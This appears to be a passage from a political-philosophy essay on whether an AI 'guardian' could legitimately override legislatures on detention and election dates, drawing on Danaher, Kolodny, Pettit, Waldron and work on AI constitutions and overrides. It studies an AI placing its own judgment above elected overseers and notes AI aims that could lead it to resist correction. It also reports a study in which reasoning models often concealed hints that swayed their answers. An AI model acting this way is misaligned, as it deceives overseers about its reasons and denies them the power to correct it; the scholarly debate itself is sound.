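Posner warned that a page of reasons may not tell a suspect why the AI decided as it did. Tasioulas shares Rost's worries about explanations that are secret or too hard to follow, but adds that an explanation may also be of the wrong kind. Researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures. Lex Machina, which predicts American patent cases, may predict them very well, but it uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and does not apply patent law.

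The hardest failure to detect is an AI judge giving a sound legal justification that played no part in its decision. Volokh would allow this, since he asks only that the judge's reasons support its result. Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold. They show that the decision could be lawful, but not that the law led to it, and the next decision may be wrong even if its explanation is just as good.

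In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more often, and answering a quiz differs from deciding whether to detain someone. Still, a custody AI could fail in the same way if a stray remark in the police log tipped its decision and its written reasons discussed liberty without mentioning the remark.

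Judges' opinions leave things out too, as Posner acknowledged. Pasquale cites a study that found judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost, and the judges presumably didn't give the loss as a reason. Sunstein argues that algorithms are in some respects less opaque than human minds. Tasioulas answers that the kind of explanation matters, as well as whether one is available, because finding statistical patterns is different from justifying a decision. This answer is weaker for models that set out legal arguments, but only if the arguments affect what the models decide.

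An AI has one advantage here, because engineers can rerun its decision with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a judge's. They could delete the stray remark and see whether the suspect still goes free. They could also remove the right to liberty from the AI's instructions. If the AI still ordered the release and cited another clause, that right probably had not decided the case. These tests would not explain everything that happened inside the model, and a suspect would need someone with access to the system to run them.

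The simplest machines are the easiest to trust on the reasons for their actions. When a timer opens a cell after 96 hours, the stated reason, that the time is up, is exactly why the door opened. Tasioulas allows that older rule-based systems, whose rules people can state in ordinary language, might ease his worry about explanation. But a timer cannot be used to determine whether an arrest was genuine or what liberty means. A country could use one to enforce whatever limit its legislature had set and leave those questions to a court.

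## To whom would the AI answer, and does it matter that it is not a person?

If a timer opens a cell after 96 hours and the man inside goes on to bomb a station, the public can question the legislature, which chose the limit. If the custody AI releases him against the legislature's wishes, no politician or official made that decision. People are accountable for a decision when they have to explain it to someone who can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. With a guardian AI, it is hard to say who would have to explain the decision and who could demand an explanation.

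### Developer, ministry, legislature or no one

The developer knows most about the model and can retrain it, but voters did not choose the developer. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that under German constitutional law, anyone who exercises public power must owe the position to a chain of decisions that leads back to parliament, and so to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but the state has to justify the exception, for instance by their superior expertise. A software company would struggle to show such expertise on questions like how long the police may hold someone without charge.

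The ministry that runs the cells has a better democratic claim, since its minister answers to the legislature. But it is part of the government that the AI is supposed to restrain. If the minister can retrain the AI because he dislikes the releases, the releases will stop. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* finds it unclear how anyone could protect judicial independence once advanced AI did most of the judging. The legislature has the same conflict of interest, most obviously in the election case, where the 290 would be judging a system that had stopped them from extending their terms.

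A legislature should not dismiss a judge for an unpopular ruling, but she publishes reasons, higher courts can reverse her, and the legislature can remove her for misconduct. A country could copy this compromise by letting an independent inspectorate suspend the AI for ignoring evidence, for example, but not for reading the right to liberty generously. The inspectors would have to decide whether a reading was generous or defective. Their decisions would gradually determine what the AI could do, so someone would have to hold the inspectors to account.

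It is also unclear what would count as a consequence for an AI. People avoid fines and dismissal because they care about money and work. The threat of a shutdown would deter an AI only if it had aims that a shutdown would frustrate, and those aims would also give it a reason to resist. Retraining or replacing the AI corrects later decisions whether or not it has aims. That is a large part of what accountability is for, but the families of people killed at the station may also want somebody to admit fault and face consequences.

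A law could name someone to answer for the AI's decisions. If it held the minister responsible for every release, fairness would require letting him reverse them, and the AI would no longer have the final say. If it made the supplier pay damages, the supplier would have a financial interest in how the AI interpreted liberty. Victims of a bombing by someone the AI had released would probably win more money than a man held three weeks too long, so the supplier's insurance would cost least if the AI kept people locked up.

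### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), written before computers made many official decisions, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no one bears responsibility for what the whole system does. Tyranny traditionally meant government that did not have to account for itself. By that definition, Arendt thought, rule by nobody was the most tyrannical kind, because no one could be asked to answer for its actions.

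*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, an essay comparing algorithms with older bureaucracies, says that the people behind algorithmic systems "disappear behind an algorithmic curtain". In an older bureaucracy, a suspect's family could at least find the clerk who had lost the form.

Arendt's description does not fit the custody AI perfectly, because people did make the choices that led to the release. A court with access to the training records and the contract might trace those choices more easily than a decision recorded in paper files. But each person made a much smaller choice than the release itself, such as an annotator preferring one chatbot answer to another or an official signing a purchase order. None of them chose the four-day limit, so none of them can explain why it was set at four days.

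### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher raised a related problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means government organised around computer algorithms that limit how people can take part in decisions. He worries that governments will adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and end up with decisions that nobody can understand. He sets aside the possibility of machines seizing power for their own ends.

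His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The purpose is easy to understand and the system wastes less. But nobody can keep track of where everything is, so workers can't find an item unless the software tells them where it is.

Danaher adapts Estlund's argument against rule by those who know more. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. If the state is to respect citizens as equals while coercing them, he thinks they must be able to examine the factors behind a system's decisions as well as know its purpose. He responds to the suggestion that the programmers are the real rulers by arguing that even they may not understand the system, and that if they did,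 citizens would merely have exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by experts.

Danaher is also pessimistic about remedies. Abandoning algorithms would mean giving up benefits such as catching tax evaders and perhaps reducing officials' bias. Human reviewers might be unable to follow the system, or might depend on experts who could. Citizens could have AI assistants explain it to them, but Danaher doubts that these would help them understand much more. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, strong players could be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

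In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra argued that worries about participation, transparency and accountability do not rule out government by AI, provided that humans control society's basic goals, can control the system and have a backup for it. These conditions exclude an AI guardian with the final say on liberty. Engel points out that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but adds that people have had thousands of years of practice in dealing with human decision-makers. The lack of similar practice with AI is a good reason for caution now, though it will weaken as people gain experience.

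Danaher was writing mainly about systems that search large datasets for patterns. The legislators understand the custody AI's view of liberty and disagree about it, so his objection applies mainly to how the AI handles individual arrests.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply a more demanding theory, on which officials' and judges' decisions are legitimate only if they serve the democratic lawmaker's ends, for reasons that fit those ends and that the public can find out. They argue that machine-learning decisions tend to fail this test because they rest on opaque statistical operations, though some uses are much less worrying than others, especially where other institutions make sure that citizens still receive reasons. On this theory, openness alone would not make the custody AI's decisions legitimate,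 because it could publish every step of its reasoning and still work against the ends of the legislature that passed the law. Its defenders would have to say that the bill of rights expresses the lawmaker's deeper ends, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

If nobody solves these problems and the AI answers to no one, that might matter less than it seems, according to one theory of democracy. The philosopher Niko Kolodny proposed the theory in *Rule Over None* (2014) and used it in *The Pecking Order* (2023) to explain why states need justification and why people object to corruption and paternalism.

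Kolodny's central idea is that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny 2022) describes this as a claim against inferiority "to another natural individual", meaning a human being and not an organisation. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny explains that one person is inferior to another if he has more power over her than she has over him, if people generally obey his commands and not hers, or if he receives kinds of respect that she does not. The relationship has to last, so a single bad bargain does not create it.

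An equal vote protects a citizen because no other individual has greater influence that puts him above her. The people as a whole still have far more power than she does, but Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to compare her rank with a collective's, like asking whether she is the equal of Indonesia or Procter & Gamble.

The theory appears to support the following argument about the custody AI:

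1. Undemocratic rule is wrong because it places some people beneath others.
2. Only a natural person can stand above someone in this way.
3. The AI is not a natural person, so it does not place voters beneath itself.
4. If the AI's power also gives no human being more influence than anyone else, it does not place voters beneath another person.
5. So the AI's rule does not commit the wrong that makes undemocratic rule objectionable.

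Kolodny's examples are states, churches and companies, so applying his theory to AI is an inference, and the result is odd. A voter overruled by supreme court justices can complain that nine people stand above her, and the justices' defenders must answer that complaint. A voter overruled by the AI could not make the same complaint, because the AI is not a natural person.

Kolodny accepts that artificial agents can still wrong people by violating their bodies or property, or by leaving them with worse options than they are entitled to. A man the AI wrongly kept in a cell would have a serious complaint of this kind. But his complaint would be about what the AI did to him, and he would have it even if voters had elected the AI.

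### The people behind the machine

The argument fails for any AI that a few people can alter. Kolodny says that someone can be inferior to each of several people because they share power over that person, as when a family collectively owns a slave. The minister who can order a new version of the custody AI and the engineers who can train one similarly share power over it.

An experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues suggests that developers' choices matter. They gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means causing the death of one. The models broadly agreed about pulling a lever to divert the trolley. Gemini, Llama and Mistral were also quite willing to push a heavy person off a bridge or sacrifice one patient to save five others, while Claude was very reluctant. Gemini readily changed its answers when told to reason differently,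 but it was hard to move Claude towards utilitarian answers. The trolley problem is very different from custody law, but locking up suspects to protect other people raises a related question.

Kolodny thinks power over other people can be unobjectionable if it belongs to an office and not personally to whoever holds it. This is possible when impersonal reasons justify the power and the holder uses no more discretion than those reasons require. An engineer who set the AI's limit to please his firm's biggest customer would fail this test. An honest engineer would do better but would still need a great deal of discretion to decide what "liberty" means. Kolodny also thinks power is less troubling when it is narrow, easy to escape or open to appeal, so the complaint would be much milder if a court could reverse the AI within a week.

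He adds that when power is as extensive as the state's, everyone subject to it should have an equal opportunity to influence its use. Giving voters that influence over the AI would answer the complaint about the engineers, but it would also let them end the releases.

The argument works best for an AI that nobody can alter, which on most other grounds would be the worst kind of guardian to have. Once its makers had died, no living person would stand above anyone else because of it. Kolodny remarks, in a discussion of wealth, that a poor person of a past century need not be subordinate to a rich person of this one. He can accept that his objection is weakest against such a guardian, because he doesn't claim that inferiority is the only thing that can be wrong with a government. But it means that the absence of a human superior is not enough to make a guardian acceptable.

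### Losing a say that nobody gains

Citizens might also object that they have lost influence even if nobody has gained it. Before the AI intervened, each had an equal say in how long the police could hold a suspect, and afterwards none had any. They have equal influence in both cases, so equality alone can't explain the loss. Waldron's defence of majority voting can, because he cares how much weight each opinion gets as well as whether the weights are equal.

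If the people who installed the AI or keep it running could restore the voters' say and choose not to, the voters have a complaint against them, whether or not those people gained any power for themselves. A defender of the AI could reply that people can lose control without anyone wronging them. For example, if a flood destroyed the cells, the police could not enforce the detention law, but its supporters would have suffered no injustice. The AI is different from the flood because people installed it and keep it running.

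How much citizens have lost depends partly on why they want a say. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants, mostly students, earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it as tax to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance decided which organisation got the money. Participants could pay for a system that took account of their votes, and they paid more when their own vote had more influence. They also paid their tax more honestly. But most correctly expected others to vote for organisations that they themselves liked. Engel concludes that they wanted a say so that the money would go where they wanted.

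If voters generally feel this way, an AI that produced results they liked would deprive them of less than it seems. But small donations are a poor guide to how people feel about prison, and most participants in the latest Global Dialogues survey did not want an AI to make the rules, even a more accurate one.

This objection has little force in the election case, where the AI's refusal gives citizens more of a say.

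### Power that nobody has to use

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has a different account of what makes power objectionable. In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because his good treatment depends on the master's mood. By Pettit's test, people are free from domination if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

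Kolodny points out that a dominator under this definition need not be human, since the will could belong to a state, a company or an artificial agent. An AI that is nobody's superior could therefore still dominate people. But the definition does require a will, so a jammed door does not dominate the man it traps, even though he is as stuck as if a jailer had locked him in.

Whether the custody AI is more like the door or the jailer depends on what counts as having a will. In *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List treat something as an agent if it has goals and acts to achieve them based on a picture of its surroundings. They give the example of a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. By that standard, a system that monitors arrests and acts to prevent long detentions would probably be an agent. But few people would say the robot has a will that could dominate anyone,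 so domination may require more than this minimal agency.

If the AI has no will, it cannot dominate the voters itself, and any domination would come from the minister and engineers who control it. If nobody controlled it, then strictly speaking nobody would dominate the voters, even if they could do little about the releases.

If the AI does have a will, Pettit thinks that an unchecked power to interfere is enough for domination. An AI that had accepted every law for ten years would still dominate citizens if it could block the next one as it saw fit. Kolodny objects that no one could escape domination so defined, even in a perfect democracy, because everyone else could in principle join forces against any one person, and nobody would be left to stop them. He thinks what matters is how people can expect those with power to actually use it.

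Pettit argues that a government does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. He suggests asking whether people who lose a decision can blame bad luck rather than a hostile will. A supporter of the detention law could blame bad luck after losing an election, but she would find that harder after a release she could not affect by voting.

Pettit's theory also gives the AI some support. A law that lets the police hold anyone for a month without charge exposes people to police discretion, which is the kind of power he objects to. The AI protects suspects from that discretion but exposes them to its own. On his account, the safer of the two is the one that citizens can control, which in this case is the police, as long as elections continue.

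### If the AI had aims of its own

Some of these objections depend on whether the AI is an agent with aims of its own, and others do not.

| Objection | AI without aims of its own | AI with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is accountable | People can correct it, but threatening it is pointless | Threats might work, but it might resist correction |
| Citizens can't follow its decisions (Danaher) | Applies | Applies |
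| Voters lose their say | Applies | Applies |
| It places voters beneath another person (Kolodny) | Applies if a few people control it | The same, unless the AI itself counts as an individual |
| It dominates people (Pettit) | Applies only to the people who control it | Applies to the AI too |

None of these theories settles whether any existing system has such aims. Danaher avoids the question by writing about algorithms that people use, and Engel also discusses AI as a tool for governments and voters. Engel's conclusion that new technology can make government more or less legitimate, depending on how governments use it, does not require the AI to be an agent.

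Whether the AI is a person matters most for the argument that a machine cannot be anyone's superior. It makes sense to exclude organisations as superiors because Indonesia, for example, is not an individual with whom anyone could be equal. An AI with a lasting character and its own point of view would be harder to exclude. If intelligent aliens took over the government, people would surely feel that the aliens stood above them, even though they were not human. An AI's supporters may therefore have to choose between arguing that it understands and cares about liberty as a good judge would and arguing that it is too unlike a person to rule over anyone, because the first claim makes the second harder to defend.

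## Could citizens authorise such an AI and keep the power to overrule it?

Suppose the country holds a referendum before it switches on the custody AI, and 60% of voters agree that the system should follow its own reading of the right to liberty even against a later legislature. A voter who dislikes the releases would then get a better answer when she asks why the AI prevailed, because her country chose this arrangement in a referendum where her vote counted as much as anyone's.

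### Ulysses and his crew

Defenders of constitutions often explain this kind of consent with the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast and ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-binding. His book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) applies it to constitutions and quotes an older version of the comparison, in which kings act like Ulysses when they tell their judges to ignore royal commands that break established law.

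The philosopher János Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) why Ulysses's order to be tied to the mast works as a precommitment. Ulysses thinks clearly when he gives the order and knows that the Sirens' song will cloud his judgement, so he can call that decision his own and disown his later demand to be released. His crew also use no judgement, because they only follow an exact instruction to keep him tied until the ship has passed the island.

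Waldron argues in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) that constitutions have neither feature. Ulysses is one man, while a country's citizens can disagree in good faith for decades. If 60% back the custody AI today and 55% want 30 days' detention ten years later, the majority has shifted through ordinary disagreement, not madness. The referendum lets one side of that disagreement bind the other. The crew's instruction was also definite, whereas someone has to interpret a right to liberty. A timer set at 96 hours would resemble Ulysses' crew, but the custody AI has to use judgement, like a crew told to stop him from doing anything unwise.

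Voting to authorise such an AI would not by itself make its power democratic. González-Ricoy (2013) explains in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* that Waldron thinks a people can vote for an undemocratic arrangement without making it democratic. A referendum that abolished elections would be an example. González-Ricoy defends precommitment against this criticism by asking what else must hold before constitutional rights count as democratic.

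Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also condemn elected legislatures, which Waldron wants to defend. Legislators are a tiny part of the population, they sometimes vote against what most citizens think, and they use their own judgement. If citizens can govern themselves through such a body, then self-government doesn't require a mad Ulysses or an exact instruction. Kis thinks people may bind themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions, provided that they keep control of it by some other means. This is a good reply, but it depends on citizens having that control. Voters control legislators by voting them out, and they would need a comparable way to control a guardian AI.

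Citizens need the power to overrule such an AI more than they need the power to overrule a court. The Harvard Law Review article *Parchment and Politics* examines what makes a constitution binding, since a popular president could often ignore it and it is puzzling that so many don't. An AI that controls the locks would physically constrain a president. That appeals to people who worry about presidents, but it is also the reason to settle who may overrule the AI before giving it that control.

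### Binding people who were not there

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people now. According to Kis, Holmes answers that some constraints make later choices possible. People need a settled way of making decisions before they can decide anything together, and a generation that had to argue about how to vote would never get to the issues themselves.

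Waldron replies that fixing a procedure in advance is different from ruling out a result. The two invented cases differ in this way. The date of the next election is part of the procedure, so Holmes's argument gives citizens good reason to accept an AI that keeps to a date set before they were born. A four-day limit on detention is a result, and a later generation could reach its own view about detention without inheriting that limit.

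The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* rejects an assumption it finds on both sides of this debate, that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. Countries do inherit obligations that no living citizen chose, such as old treaties and debts. But a country can renegotiate a treaty, and inherited duties are much easier to accept when there is a way out. Thomas Jefferson went further, proposing in 1789 that every constitution expire after about 19 years, the length he had calculated for a generation.

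Human institutions have never needed such a strict rule, because they change whether or not anyone plans it. Judges retire, and their replacements bring new views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list ageing and death among the past sources of instability, along with foreign intervention and social changes that favour new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do roughly all the mental work people do, could remove these causes of change. Digital copies could preserve a detailed, error-free record of the founders' intentions. AI systems could apply that record to new situations, and because they would not die, the work would not pass to successors with other ideas. They think an institution run this way could last for millions of years if it also had enough power to defeat its rivals.

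This claim concerns what is technically possible, and it requires a dominant institution unlike a national custody system. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes another route, in which defending territory becomes so much easier than attacking it that whoever holds power can keep it indefinitely. The problem could arise here without either scenario. Almost everyone who voted in the referendum would be dead within sixty or seventy years, and ordinary maintenance could keep a system's interpretation of liberty unchanged for that long.

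The simplest protection is an expiry date. The referendum could authorise the custody AI for ten years, after which it would lose its power over the cells unless voters renewed it. Expiry is better than a right to repeal because it requires supporters to assemble a majority to keep the system, instead of requiring opponents to assemble one to remove it.

### Who writes the text?

Citizens who authorise an AI also need to know what they are authorising, and at present companies write the documents that shape their models. The political economist Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), calls Anthropic's constitution for Claude "enlightened absolutism, written down". Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text, and can rewrite it at any time. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic seize power illegitimately, but Hall thinks this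 is beside the point because the company could retrain the model to approve of whatever the company does.

Hall draws a comparison with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound his successors to either. England did better after 1688, when the Crown needed Parliament's assent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans, so a king who broke this arrangement would have run out of money. Hall proposes that Anthropic start with an outside board of five to seven people who can see its safety evaluations and delay a release by 90 days.

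Some of this criticism is harsh on a company that sells a chatbot, since a customer who dislikes Claude's values can use something else. A detainee can't choose another custody system, so the criticism applies much more strongly to a guardian AI. Hall's board would only partly answer it, because the board could stop a supplier from quietly changing how the system interprets liberty, but the original interpretation would still be the supplier's.

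In 2023 Anthropic, with help from the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft a "collective constitution" for a chatbot. The participants, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that sorts people into groups by how they vote. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 proposals, and the organisers kept those that had support across the groups. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The two texts shared about half their ideas, though the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's text showed less bias on questions about nine social characteristics, including disability and physical appearance.

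So public drafting is feasible, and it changed the model a little without making it less capable. But the method keeps only what people agree on, and a guardian AI matters most where they disagree. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights or the reverse, so neither view went into the text. The dispute over detention raises a very similar question, and an AI trained on such a document would have to get its answer from another source.

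Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 members, citizens chosen at random, would train for three months and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts, and each new Council could keep, amend or replace them. Frazier acknowledges that earlier experiments disappointed. The votes Facebook once held on its policies failed because of low turnout, and he thinks Meta's later Oversight Board has no direct connection to users.

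Random selection avoids the turnout problem and would make the Council a democratic author, but a weak restraint on the majority. If 58% of citizens supported the detention law, the same share as in the legislature, a random hundred citizens would contain a majority against it only about 4% of the time, unless the training changed their minds. Frazier's choice of three texts also creates a loophole. A ministry buying a custody AI could pick whichever approved constitution protected suspects least, so one text would be better for this purpose.

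A country could have a small body draft the AI's constitution and then put it to a vote by everyone. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* describes how Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law, and about two thirds of voters then approved the change they recommended. But Irish voters were answering a definite question, whereas a constitution for an AI can run to eighty pages.

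American law adds an obstacle, because the First Amendment protects much of what companies put in their AI constitutions, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* Their reason is that identifiable people write these documents to express values. A statute that dictated a model's political outlook would regulate speech by its content, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. It might also compel speech, as a Florida law did when it required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The government could answer that the text is just machine instructions written in English. McMullan and Frazier accept this for provisions such as warnings about medical advice, but not for views on honesty or whistleblowing.

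No court has yet decided whether free-speech law stops citizens from rewriting, through their government, the AI that everyone consults at home. Even if it does, citizens could still write the rules for a guardian AI used in custody, because the state buys that system. McMullan and Frazier think the government may refuse to buy models that fail its specifications.

### Objections that leave the last word to legislators

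The AI will sometimes misread the text however citizens write it, and weak review is the best-known way to let an unelected body object without having the last word. Britain's record suggests that weak review can protect suspects, though slowly. In December 2004 the country's highest court declared that a statute allowing indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with their rights. Most of the men stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with restrictions on movement and contact that fell short of prison. But after a Scottish court declared the ban on voting by prisoners incompatible in 2007, Parliament never changed the statute.

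New Zealand has gone further since Waldron described its system in 2006. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that judges may declare a statute inconsistent with the bill of rights, and a 2022 law requires the government to respond in parliament. In November 2022 the court declared that the voting age of 18 was unjustified age discrimination. The government had to respond, but the voting age for parliamentary elections stayed at 18.

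The most recent test comes from Canada. Quebec's Bill 21, which became law in 2019, bars teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. The legislature protected the law in advance by invoking section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had used the clause validly, according to the Court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026).

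According to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (Torys, 2026), four of the seven judges held that a court may still declare that such a law violates rights, because section 33 suspends the legal consequences of a violation without removing the right. Yet the Court issued no declaration. The other three judges thought it had no power to, and Justice Martin, one of the four, thought it unnecessary because she would have struck down the main provisions for treating women unequally, a ground that did not win a majority. *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers expect the ruling to prompt more challenges to laws that use the clause.

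The case also tests Waldron's complaint that legislators who use the clause seem to be rejecting rights when they only interpret them differently. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, sees Quebec's action as such a rejection and says the legislature implicitly acknowledged that the law was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Wagner took a more favourable view, placing Bill 21 "within a free and democratic society" (quoted in CityNews, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law*, 2026).

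The legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy made a strong reply to Waldron. He argued that a legislature with an override has no democratic grievance, because if voters punish politicians for using it, that is the voters' choice. Waldron was not persuaded, but he conceded that perhaps no wording could avoid the awkwardness. Goldsworthy's point has grown stronger since then. Canada's notwithstanding clause was rarely used when they wrote, but CityNews reports that Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have all used it since 2019, on subjects from transgender youth to political advertising.

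A country designing an override for an AI could at least word it better. The 290 legislators could re-enact the detention law with a statement that they have considered the AI's objection and interpret the right to liberty differently. This would describe the dispute accurately, though opponents would still quote the AI's objection against the legislators.

Section 33 cannot override the Charter's democratic rights, so all seven judges struck down a part of Bill 21 that would have required members of Quebec's legislature to sit with their faces uncovered. Those rights also limit a legislature's life to five years, except in war or a similar emergency, when it can continue if no more than a third of members vote against the extension. Canada's rules therefore treat the two invented cases differently. A legislature could insist on the detention law by a simple majority, but 290 votes out of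 500 would not be enough to postpone the election.

### Five settings for an override

The table applies five possible overrides to both cases. Each assumes that the AI has objected and that the 290 want to go ahead.

| Setting | Detention case | Election case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI publishes reasons and ministers must reply | The law applies at once | The postponement goes ahead |
| The law waits 60 days, then a simple majority may confirm it | The law starts two months late if the 290 hold together | The election survives only if polling day falls within the 60 days |
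| A simple majority may re-enact the law after the next election | The law waits for up to a full term | The election takes place first |
| Two thirds may override at once | The 290 fail | The 290 fail, but a wartime coalition could succeed |
| Ministers may appeal to a human court | Judges decide | Judges decide, if they can rule in time |

Public reasons restrict the majority least. They suit the detention case better than the election case, because citizens whom the AI persuades can vote on detention but have to wait two years to vote on the postponement.

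Waldron's own remedy for panic is delay. Kis reports his view that outbreaks of hysteria are brief, so a country can deal with them by slowing the legislature down and needs no judges to overrule it. Sweden has a similar rule, under which ten members of parliament can force a year's delay on a bill that limits certain rights, unless five sixths of those voting want to proceed. In 2011 a minority used the rule against a bill that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' calls. Parliament passed it a year later, so the delay prevented haste but gave no permanent protection.

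The delay has a drawback whichever default the designers choose. If the AI keeps releasing suspects during the 60 days, some of them may be dangerous. If it holds them, the delay doesn't help people arrested in the first week after a bombing, when panicking police are most likely to pick up the wrong person.

Requiring a two-thirds vote to override the AI is hard to defend in the detention case. It gives the law's opponents more weight than its supporters, and if the AI has misread the right to liberty, just over a third of legislators can keep the mistake in place for decades. The objection is weaker in the election case, because citizens lose little if the AI is wrong and the vote goes ahead on time.

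The human court can reduce errors even if it is no more accurate than the AI, provided that it checks the AI instead of replacing it. In the earlier example in which 5 of 100 laws violate rights, an AI that is 90% accurate blocks 14 laws and makes 10 errors. Suppose a block takes effect only if a court with the same accuracy agrees, and the court makes its mistakes independently. Together they stop about 4 of the 5 violations and wrongly block about 1 sound law. Total errors fall from 10 to about 2, compared with 5 if nobody reviewed the laws.

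That is a large gain from a simple rule, but it disappears if the judges consult the same model before deciding. Waldron's objection also still applies, because the court and the AI together would defeat about five laws in every hundred instead of fourteen.

### The same key opens it for everyone

Any override that lets citizens correct a mistaken AI also lets a majority defeat a correct one. If the 290 can overrule the releases because the AI has misunderstood liberty, they can also do so because they want to lock up people they dislike. Making the override harder to use protects the suspects from the majority, but it also makes the AI's mistakes harder to correct. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, presents the problem to his students through Ulysses's crew, who hear him give two contradictory orders and have to know which Ulysses to trust.

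The story of Ulysses contains a partial answer. He told his crew to untie him once they had passed the island, so they only had to check where the ship was, not judge whether he was sane. An AI that decided whether legislators were panicking or had thoughtfully changed their minds would again have the last word. An election gives the AI a test similar to the crew's. The law waits until citizens have voted, and the AI applies it if the new legislature passes it again by a simple majority. Sweden changes its constitution in much this way, by two identical votes with a general election between them.

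This setting solves the election case almost completely, because the legislators can't postpone the next election by a vote that takes effect only after it. In the detention case, it hands the dispute to the people both sides claim to speak for. That answers Bickel better than any appeal to the AI's accuracy.

This arrangement has weaknesses, though. Voters choose a government for many reasons, so the 290 might return because of the economy and claim approval for 30 days' detention. A separate question on the ballot paper would give a clearer answer, but it would risk a national campaign about whichever group the police mostly arrest. Waiting for an election also does harm when the AI is wrong. If the AI read the right to liberty as forbidding quarantine, an epidemic could spread for up to four years before voters had their say. The court could deal with this if the AI's block lapsed unless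 judges confirmed it within, say, two weeks.

The country would have to entrench the rule, because if it were an ordinary statute, the 290 could repeal it and enforce the detention law the next day. Entrenchment brings back the complaint about binding later generations, but in a mild form if any change to the rule also takes effect after the next election, since no majority would then have to wait longer than one term. Someone must also certify that an election took place and that the new vote was valid. An electoral commission or court that publishes its finding would be safer than the AI, which could refuse to recognise a result it distrusts, or the ministry, which would let the government lie.

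A lasting majority is the hardest case, because its wish to override the right does not pass. Quebec has held two general elections since it adopted Bill 21, and in 2024 its legislature renewed the override until 2029. Joe Ortona, who chairs the school board that brought the challenge, told CityNews that the ruling was "the end of the legal road" and that his side would keep the issue before voters. Suppose the police use the detention law almost entirely against one small religious community, and the country re-elects the 290 knowing this. Under the fresh-election rule, the AI would have protected that community for a single term, and would then have to keep its detained members locked up for 30 days.
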